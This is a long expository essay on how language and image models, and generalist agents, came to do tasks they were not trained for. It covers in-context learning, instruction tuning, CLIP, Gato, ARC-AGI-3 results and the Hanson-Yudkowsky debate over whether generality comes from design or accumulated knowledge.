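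Patel's complaint is also about more than forgetting, since a model that never forgot might still learn little from one mistake. An employee may need to hear only once that a client dislikes long emails, and a model can keep that fact in a note. It is less clear that notes can replace practice for skills that people find hard to put into words, and the saxophone example rests on the assumption that they can't.

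A trial lasting several months could settle much of this. Researchers would give the same job to two copies of a model and some newly hired people. Both copies would have a long context and their own notes, but only one would update its weights from experience. The job would need to include skills absent from the training data, and the researchers would regularly retest old ones. If the copy with fixed weights improved as steadily as the new employees, Patel and Karpathy would be wrong about the need for continual learning. If it levelled off while the other copy kept improving and lost no old skills, they would be right. The 2026 experiments are far smaller. Marek and colleagues taught a model four toy tasks in sequence, and Ganguli used at most six kinds of text.

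## How language and image models came to do tasks they were not trained for

Most language systems of the 2010s, like image classifiers, needed further training for each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that a system typically needed thousands of examples or more per task, whereas a person can often start from one sentence of instructions. Their model, GPT-3, could often do the same, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token of a text.

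### Many tasks in one prediction

A single sentence can show why such training covers so much:

> In Lisbon, the capital of **Portugal**, she bought two *bolos* at 3 euros each, paid **6** euros and ate both **cakes** on the tram.

A model needs a fact about geography to give "Portugal" a high probability. It has to multiply to predict "6", and "cakes" is much easier to predict if it can translate the Portuguese word. The same weights produce every prediction, so this one sentence trains the network a little on three tasks for which researchers would once have built three systems, and nobody has to label anything.

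In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described the AI systems of the time as "narrow experts" and suspected that training on one task at a time was a major cause. But the two most ambitious attempts at joint training on language tasks had combined only 10 and 17 datasets. A network needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise within a task, so it might need as many tasks to generalise across them. Nobody could build that many datasets by hand, and Radford and colleagues saw models that could do tasks they were not trained for as a way around this problem.

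Radford's group argued that the web already contained examples of the tasks. A translation system estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), and ordinary text can supply the task along with the input. One page they found quotes a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Learning to predict "parfum" there reduces the same error that a translation system is trained to reduce.

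OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, without training on any of the test's 127,000 examples. It matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on them. It did poorly on questions with no passage to consult. Brown's group reports that it scored 4% on one such test, Natural Questions.

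### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

GPT-2 made some errors because its input did not make the task clear. In the LAMBADA test, a program has to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in GPT-2's input showed that the word had to end the sentence. Most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it.

Brown and colleagues solved this by putting worked examples in the prompt. For a task in which the model has to remove stray symbols from a word, such a *few-shot prompt* might look like this:

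```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
c.a!n/d l-e = candle
g!a r/d.e,n = garden
p/l-a!n.e t =
```

A language model can do a task it was not trained for if the prompt includes a few examples of that task. The examples make the correct answer the most probable continuation, so the model does the task just by predicting text, and its weights do not change. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) called this *in-context learning*.

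A network with fixed weights can respond to examples in a prompt because the examples are part of its input. In a Transformer, each token has a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. How much each earlier token contributes depends on how closely its list matches the current token's. Training fixes how the network compares these lists, but the results depend on the prompt. For instance, some parts of trained models find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

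GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but on a far larger scale. Its prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, with an instruction or question alone, with one example, and with several examples.

| Task | No examples | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
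| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Reversing a word's letters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned model that also answered without consulting documents, which scored 60.5%. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an earlier Google model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

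Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million weights up, and found that larger ones gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the smallest version's by almost 20. Arithmetic improved abruptly with size. The 13-billion-weight version solved only about half of two-digit addition and subtraction problems, while GPT-3 solved 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions. Scaling laws had predicted the fall in GPT-3's loss, but not this jump in arithmetic.

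GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, four-digit numbers about 25% of the time and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. It can't have memorised many of the answers, because only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test appeared in its training data. But a complete procedure for addition would work for numbers of any length. GPT-3 often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it had learned an unreliable version of the procedure.

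GPT-3 did poorly on some tests that involve comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its questions were written to fool language models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored no better than chance on ANLI, and the largest did clearly better only in the third of the test's three rounds. Brown's group suspected that such comparisons are difficult for a model that reads strictly from left to right.

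In 2018 Marcus saw no mechanism for deep learning to learn a concept from a definition. Two years later, researchers gave GPT-3 the made-up verb "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, and it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The grammar is odd and the researchers tried only a handful of such words, but the model had used a definition that was new to it.

### Training models to follow instructions

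Web pages rarely consist of an instruction followed by a good response, so a model trained only on web text may continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. *Instruction tuning* addresses this by fine-tuning the model on many tasks phrased as instructions.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets and tested it on types of task left out of the tuning. The tuned model, FLAN, performed substantially better on these tasks than the original model and beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. On ANLI, where GPT-3 had done poorly, FLAN did much better without examples than GPT-3 did with them. The gains depended on the number of tuning datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions. Training on some tasks had improved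 performance on others, a kind of transfer that critics had found missing in game-playing agents.

The method also worked on a smaller scale. T0, a model from the BigScience research project with 11 billion weights, often outperformed models up to 16 times its size on tasks it was not trained to do.

To train InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had people write good responses to users' requests and rank the model's attempts. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the model to give responses that people would rank highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, though its tuning data contained few examples of either.

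### Classifiers that read their labels

An ImageNet classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI system that removed this restriction. OpenAI collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, f, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, g. For each batch of image-text pairs, training raises the match score f·g for the true pairs and lowers it for all other combinations.

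To classify a photograph, the user writes a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a leopard". CLIP gives label k the probability

exp(f·gₖ/τ) / Σ exp(f·gⱼ/τ),

where τ is a constant learned in training. This is the classifier's usual last step, with one change. In the earlier transfer experiments, researchers had to fit the weights for each label to labelled pictures. CLIP's text network computes the corresponding numbers, gₖ, from the label's name, so a new category only needs a new phrase.

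CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, equalling ResNet-50, a standard network, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50. It was also much more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. But it scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than a very simple classifier fitted to the raw pixels. The developers found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. This result supports Marcus's argument that neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training examples. CLIP worked on many kinds of picture because its training data was so varied.

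DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) could write its own answers, whereas CLIP could only choose among the phrases it received. DeepMind connected a trained image network to a trained language model with new layers, and trained only those layers so that neither model would lose its skills. Users could put pictures as well as text in a few-shot prompt. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 image and video tasks.

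Many developers now train a single network on text and images together. *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark for database queries, includes two such models in its comparison. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, handles images and video, and Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also accepts audio. Specialised images remain difficult for leading models. On a test of charts used by professionals, published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

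By 2021 this way of building systems was common enough that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed a name for it, "foundation model". They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for many applications. They also warned that every application inherits the base's defects.

### Do prompts teach tasks or only locate them?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the models learned anything new from their prompts. Perhaps training had already taught them every task, and the examples only showed which one to do. Probability theory gives this idea a precise form. If t stands for a possible task, the model's answer y to an input x can be written as

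p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, t) · p(t | x, examples),

summed over all the tasks the model can represent. Suppose a prompt contains the example "2, 2 → 4". This fits both addition and multiplication. Adding "3, 2 → 6" rules out addition, so "5, 4 →" should now produce 20. The examples have changed only the second factor, the probability of each task. The ability to multiply, in the first factor, was there before. On this reading, a prompt can't produce a skill that is missing from the sum.

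Brown's group asked whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or has already learned it during training, and thought the answer would depend on the task. The model must have learned to translate during training, but it might learn to unscramble words from the prompt, since it could rarely do so without examples.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found support for the sceptical reading. They gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. For most of the models, it fell more, usually by 3 to 16 points, when the example texts were replaced with sentences unrelated to the test inputs. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the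 link between inputs and labels, the models had not learned new tasks from their prompts.

But random labels don't teach a different rule. With two possible labels, about 8 of the 16 examples will be labeled correctly, so the examples support the ordinary rule and its reverse about equally. Even an ideal learner choosing between those two rules would fall back on the one that was more likely beforehand. Reversing every label is a better test, because all 16 examples then support the reversed rule.

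Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples with reversed labels and scored their answers against the true labels. A model that relied on its earlier training would stay accurate, while one that followed the examples would fall below 50%. Small models' accuracy changed little. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a later relative of GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. GPT-3 itself fell only to the level of guessing, which helps to explain why Min's group saw so little effect. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, confirmed the result for eight small models, with 1 to 12 billion weights, which never learned the reversed meanings.

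Instruction tuning could make models less able to follow reversed labels. With such labels, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model fell to 31%, but none of the instruction-tuned PaLM models fell below chance. The tuning had apparently made them rely more on the usual meanings of words. Not all instruction tuning can have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also tuned and still followed reversed labels.

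Giving the opposite answer may be a familiar task, so Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the inputs. Large models lost little accuracy, and small ones lost much more. The largest models could also sort lists of numbers into "foo" and "bar" by a hidden linear rule. Recognising a known task isn't enough to explain this, because the model has to work out from the examples what each label means.

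Researchers still disagree about how general this ability is. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found that where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated closely with how much memorised training data the examples drew out. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided memorised data by building patterns from random tokens. A model might see a meaningless string such as "Category 40 ids node", then other random tokens, then the start of the same string again. The models could complete such patterns, so they were not just repeating training text. But they did worse when the tokens were rare, whereas a true symbolic procedure would treat all tokens alike. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but does not amount to an independent algorithm.

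Experiments with small networks suggest that the more general ability comes from training on a wider range of tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained Transformers to work out linear functions from examples. Networks trained on a narrow range of functions could infer only functions from that range, while those trained on a wider range learned a solution that worked for all linear functions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, could predict which solution a network would adopt by weighing each solution's fit to the data against its complexity. This trade-off is close to Gwern's explanation of why a model with enough sums to predict should learn addition instead of storing answers.

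Even then, a general solution covers only tasks at least somewhat related to those in training, as *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. The sceptical reading is therefore right that training limits what large models can learn from a prompt, but it is wrong about small, artificial tasks, which they can learn this way.

### Learning from a manual

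A new employee may have to read a manual and apply it to a case it doesn't mention. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do the same, using 1,899 tasks based on material they were very unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of an invented country or the documentation for a fictional drone delivery service. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

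To solve a task, a model had to meet all of its roughly 17 requirements. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same as GPT-5.1. In the drone example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use a command that did not exist, but left out a mandatory request for airspace and failed to fill in the drone and its destination. Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from experimental data or work within a simulated environment, solving about 12% of those tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tested twelve methods for improving performance on the benchmark and found that they offered little improvement over giving the model the whole text.

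*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in different programming languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but only 0% to 11% of them in five obscure languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since these languages are deliberately awkward and human programmers find them difficult too. But a programmer's general skill should carry over better than that, and the size of the gap suggests that much of the models' skill depended on having seen a lot of code in the familiar languages. Both benchmarks tested leading models from late 2025 or early 2026, which stronger ones have since replaced.

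### What was left of the argument from narrowness

GPT-3 and CLIP disproved the sceptics' general claims that a trained neural network does only one task and that its skill does not carry over to others, though both claims remain true of AlphaGo. With one set of weights, GPT-3 could answer quiz questions, add numbers and translate, and training FLAN on some tasks improved its performance on others. The sceptics' further conclusion, that generality would need different ideas, also lost much of its support. The Transformer was a new design, but it was still trained by adjusting weights to reduce prediction error.

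Their point about favourable conditions held up better. Go offers unlimited practice with a clear score, and so does next-word prediction as long as there is text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person would need almost 5,000 years to read that much. Chollet's criticism therefore still applies, even though GPT-3 could learn a small task from a few examples. His formula divides skill by prior knowledge plus experience, so the training text counts against the model whether one treats it as experience or prior knowledge.

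Current models can attempt a very wide range of text and image tasks when given an instruction, but further training still helps in specialised fields. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of research problems in materials science, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, the best result for a general-purpose model. Qwen3.5, a much smaller model with 35 billion weights, scored 36.7% as published and 55.4% after further training in materials science.

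## One agent for many games and virtual worlds

GPT-3 and CLIP processed text and images, but many of the sceptics' examples had been agents, systems whose actions affect their next inputs. DQN and MuZero had to be trained separately for each game, and the PopArt network played only games it had been trained on. From 2022, researchers trained *generalist agents*, single networks that act in many different kinds of environments, and began testing them on games that were not in their training.

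### Gato's stream of tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, which could caption photographs, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was a Transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted every kind of data into one sequence of tokens so that they could train Gato much like a language model.

| Data | How Gato received it |
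|---|---|
| Text | Pieces of words, numbered 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order |
| Button presses | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles and torques (turning forces) | Values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, sorted into 1,024 equal bins and numbered 32,000 to 33,023 |

A scaled torque of 0.25, for example, is five-eighths of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640.

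A record of play is then a long sequence in which each moment consists of what the agent observed, a separator and what it did. Training reduces

−Σ m · log p(token | earlier tokens),

where m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned to predict what a player would do next, but not what the next screen would look like. To play a game, it predicts the tokens of one action, a program turns them back into a button press or an arm movement, and the resulting screen joins the sequence. Some tasks have identical screens and controls, so the researchers started each test with part of a successful demonstration to show Gato which task they wanted.

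DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. On more than 450 of them, about three-quarters, it scored over half as well as an expert, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The expert was usually another program specialised in that task. Gato equalled or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. Training on many kinds of task had therefore weakened Gato's Atari play. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might avoid this loss, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

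### What Gato could transfer

Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data to see whether training on the rest would help Gato learn them. They had hoped to teach the new tasks through the prompt, as with GPT-3. But Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once, sometimes just a few moments of play, and early attempts at prompting brought no significant improvement. They fine-tuned a smaller version on demonstrations instead.

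Training on all the other data gave the best results on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm. For the assembly task, training only on images and text made the network worse than starting from random weights. On a third task, collecting apples in a 3D maze, practice in similar mazes was already enough to come close to the maximum score. On the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network with random initial weights did better than any of the pretrained ones. The researchers suspected that Boxing looks too different from the other data.

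Gato could also be criticized for learning by imitation. A specialist agent first mastered each simulated task by reinforcement learning, and Gato then learned to imitate records of its play. This was the teacher-and-student method of *Policy Distillation* on a much larger scale, and adding a new game would still have required training a new teacher first.

Reed and colleagues replied that they had used imitation for convenience and that the same network could in principle learn by reinforcement. They also had a better example of transfer. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. However, Gato's earlier training had already included the arm putting red blocks on blue ones. There was good evidence of transfer between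 closely related tasks, but none of transfer between an Atari game and anything else.

### Agents in games they had not practised

The same year, a Google team led by Kuang-Huei Lee looked more closely at transfer within Atari. Its Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from records of DQN agents playing 41 games, including their clumsy early attempts. The team trained the network to predict first the score R that would follow and then an action consistent with that score, because plain imitation would have reproduced the clumsy play. During play, the researchers favoured high scores by sampling R with probability proportional to p(R)·exp(κR), where κ sets the strength of that preference. One set of weights reached roughly human level on average. On five games left out of its training, the network learned more from a small sample of play than a network starting from random weights. Training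 on some Atari games therefore helped with learning others, although the network still needed data and fine-tuning for each new game.

DeepMind's AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, could adapt to new tasks without fine-tuning. DeepMind trained it in 2023 by reinforcement learning on a vast number of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. The rules varied from task to task and were often hidden. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent had to find out which objects did this. It had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones, so training rewarded it for experimenting first and then using what it found. On new tasks designed by hand, AdA improved within minutes, about as quickly as human players, through in-context learning, with its weights unchanged. But every task used the same world, with the same physics and kinds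 of object, so AdA's success resembled that of the CoinRun agents on new levels, though its tasks were far more varied.

SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in November 2025, could play a range of commercial video games. It was built on Gemini, saw only the screen and used a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it on instructions such as finding a campfire or gathering a resource. In the games it had trained on, it completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA and came fairly close to people. It also did better than its predecessor in two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. Gemini's general knowledge presumably helped, since an agent that already knows what a campfire is has less to learn. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 still struggled with long tasks and had a short memory. Following instructions in a new game is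 also easier than working out alone how to win it.

### Language models and Pokémon

By then people were also having general language models play games, though nobody had trained these models to do so. Pokémon was a popular choice because the game waits for input, so a slow model has time to choose each button press. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. Three months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue. Its first run took about 800 hours and a second took half as long, while people usually need a few dozen hours.

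Gemini had considerable help from its *harness*, the software around a model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built Gemini's harness. It gave Gemini a text description of the map, taken from the game's memory, and used separate copies of the model for difficult routes and boulder puzzles.

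Pokémon is also a poor test of learning, because models can learn about the game from the many guides on the web. That knowledge was sometimes a handicap. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model spending many hours looking for Tea, an item that players need in a later remake but that does not exist in Pokémon Blue.

By 2026, models needed less help to play games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 finished the remake Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots and a minimal harness. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished it. But GPT-5.6 at first scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar puzzle games.

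### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of ARC, Chollet's set of unfamiliar puzzles. In the first two, the test-taker works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. Language models scored poorly on the first version, however large they were, until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the harder second one.

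The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of short games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. The system prompt states only that this is a game and the goal is to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

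The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, with thinking time left out. For each level it is

[min(1.15, h/a)]²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. A level that the agent does not finish scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It gets

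(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%.

Because the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, an agent that finished every level with three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent solved very little, or that it solved a lot but used many more actions than the baseline.

The human figures also need careful interpretation. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed, which is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48%.

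### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 scored over 99% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Part of that rise came from a change in the harness. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI objected in July that this made its model look much worse than it was. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and compress long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now also tests models with a "Provider Adapter", which uses the developer's own methods for retaining reasoning and compressing histories. The table gives scores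 in per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Standard figures for the last three models.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it is the same for all developers, and because the foundation thinks a truly general system should manage with it. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute earlier and doesn't have to rely on written notes. The adapter also contains no advice about the games.

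The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses that do contain such advice, designed around three public games, and then tested them on other games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of what the researchers had designed for particular kinds of game did not carry over to others.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most direct comparison with people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept track of games in notes, using a shorthand it made up as it played. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing and which way it faces. A model that worked out the rules usually played about as efficiently as a person,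 although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could win.

Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they completed.

### Learning a new game as efficiently as a person

The leading models now need no more practice than people on this kind of game. This contradicts Marcus's and Kurenkov's description of game-playing programs as needing orders of magnitude more games than a human beginner. Astra first played each game during the test and could not practice it millions of times in a simulator beforehand.

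ARC-AGI-3 keeps several of the convenient properties on Kurenkov's list. Its games are deterministic, they pause while the player thinks, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize cites the limited format and fixed goals as reasons not to call Astra a general intelligence. Pokémon FireRed is longer and involves chance, but it also pauses while the player thinks, and the models had been trained on text about it.

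Practice on similar games during training could also explain some of the result. The foundation believes this happened with the earlier versions of the test. When Gemini 3 was given grids of plain numbers, its reasoning referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although nobody had mentioned ARC or the colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept most games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. A developer could still generate many imitations, and outsiders can't check how many GPT-6 trained on.

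A more convincing demonstration would use full-length games that studios finished after the model's training ended and that nobody preparing the agent had seen. The agent and human newcomers would play from the screen, in real time, with the same controls, and researchers would record how much play each needed to reach the same points. If the agent needed no more play than the median newcomer in nearly all the games, including some with chance, hidden information and human opponents, it would be fair to say that it learns new games as efficiently as people do.

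Even that would not satisfy Chollet's definition, under which a model's training text also lowers its score. A model would match people on that measure only if it passed the same test after training on something closer to one person's experience. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, is unlikely to settle this because it is meant to test whether a model can invent new ideas.

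## Does generality come from the learner's design or from what it has absorbed?

GPT-6 Astra's ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game might come from its design, meaning the structure of its network and the rule that trains it, or from the huge amount of text and practice it has absorbed. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took opposite sides on this question in 2008, when no AI system was broad enough to test it.

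### A few insights or a large stock of knowledge

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the arguments Hanson and Yudkowsky had on the blog Overcoming Bias and later in person. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world within weeks or hours. A single project might get far ahead if ability depends on a few good ideas about design, but it can't if ability depends on a huge stock of knowledge that many people build up slowly.

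A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thought better algorithms explained most of the difference in ability. According to a review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023), he guessed that the AI of the time was about ten insights short of human level. He also thought a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind roughly as capable as a person's.

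Hanson attributed most human ability to what earlier people had worked out. He expected ordinary society to outcompete a group of people with better-designed brains who were left in a forest, because society has so much more accumulated knowledge. He thought powerful design ideas were rare, and that a useful tool also needs thousands of small improvements from the people who build and use it.

### Cyc

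Hanson saw promise in Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense. Since 1984, Lenat's staff had been entering facts by hand in formal logic, such as one linking "Bob" to "engineer" through "works as". Lenat had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they contain so little knowledge. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson summed up this lesson as "architecture is overrated" and called it a reasonable view.

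Yudkowsky replied that Cyc's statements meant something only to the people who read them. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. Cyc could still check some simple logic, but it would contain no knowledge about engineers, because "Bob works as an engineer" had never given it more information than "G17 G18 G19" would.

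One reader objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias that a large enough set of statements would fit only one interpretation, even without the names. Language models give this objection some support. Their tokens are numbers, and renumbering all of them before training would not change what a model could learn. With enough text, a model can predict that "Paris" goes with "France" solely from which tokens occur together. Cyc had much less content and no comparable way of learning from it.

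Hanson also expected programs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing, since Cyc is more structured, but the reverse happened. Cyc's owners say it has about 25 million hand-entered statements, and leading language models do without them. Another reader had asked in 2008 whether an AI might skip such databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is roughly how developers came to train language models. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but not against the importance of knowledge, because language models absorb far more of it than Cyc ever held.

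### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program without studying human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for the importance of design, writing that the program had thrown away centuries of human tactics and teaching and played better as a result. If Hanson were right, he argued, that knowledge should have protected human players from a newcomer. One laboratory had also moved far ahead of everyone else with a program simpler than its predecessor. Yudkowsky had not foreseen such speed either, and had lost money betting against it.

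Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most software combines such tools in ways so intricate that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. *How Different AGI Software*, which Hanson wrote after an earlier exchange about AlphaGo, compared a Go program to one firm's product and a general AI to a nation's economy. A single invention can transform a product, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it combines the work of many firms.

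Neither man thought AlphaGo Zero was a general AI, so it was weak evidence about where generality comes from. As a better test, Hanson suggested looking at how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be.

### Many services or one broad training

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a view closer to Hanson's in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could come to perform nearly every task without any single system that could perform them all. Developers would build separate services for translation, engineering design, programming and so on, and increasingly automate the work of building them. The same development process would produce a service for each new task. Generality would belong to that process, much as DeepMind's training method could handle 49 Atari games although each network played only one.

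In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the researcher Richard Ngo distinguished training a system on each task from training it broadly and relying on it to generalise to new tasks. He compared task-by-task training to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a specially designed device for each use. He doubted that this approach would work for a job like running a company, because a chief executive's decisions can take years to show results and nobody could collect enough attempts to train on. People do the job with abilities that evolved for other purposes, and Ngo expected AI systems to do it by generalising too.

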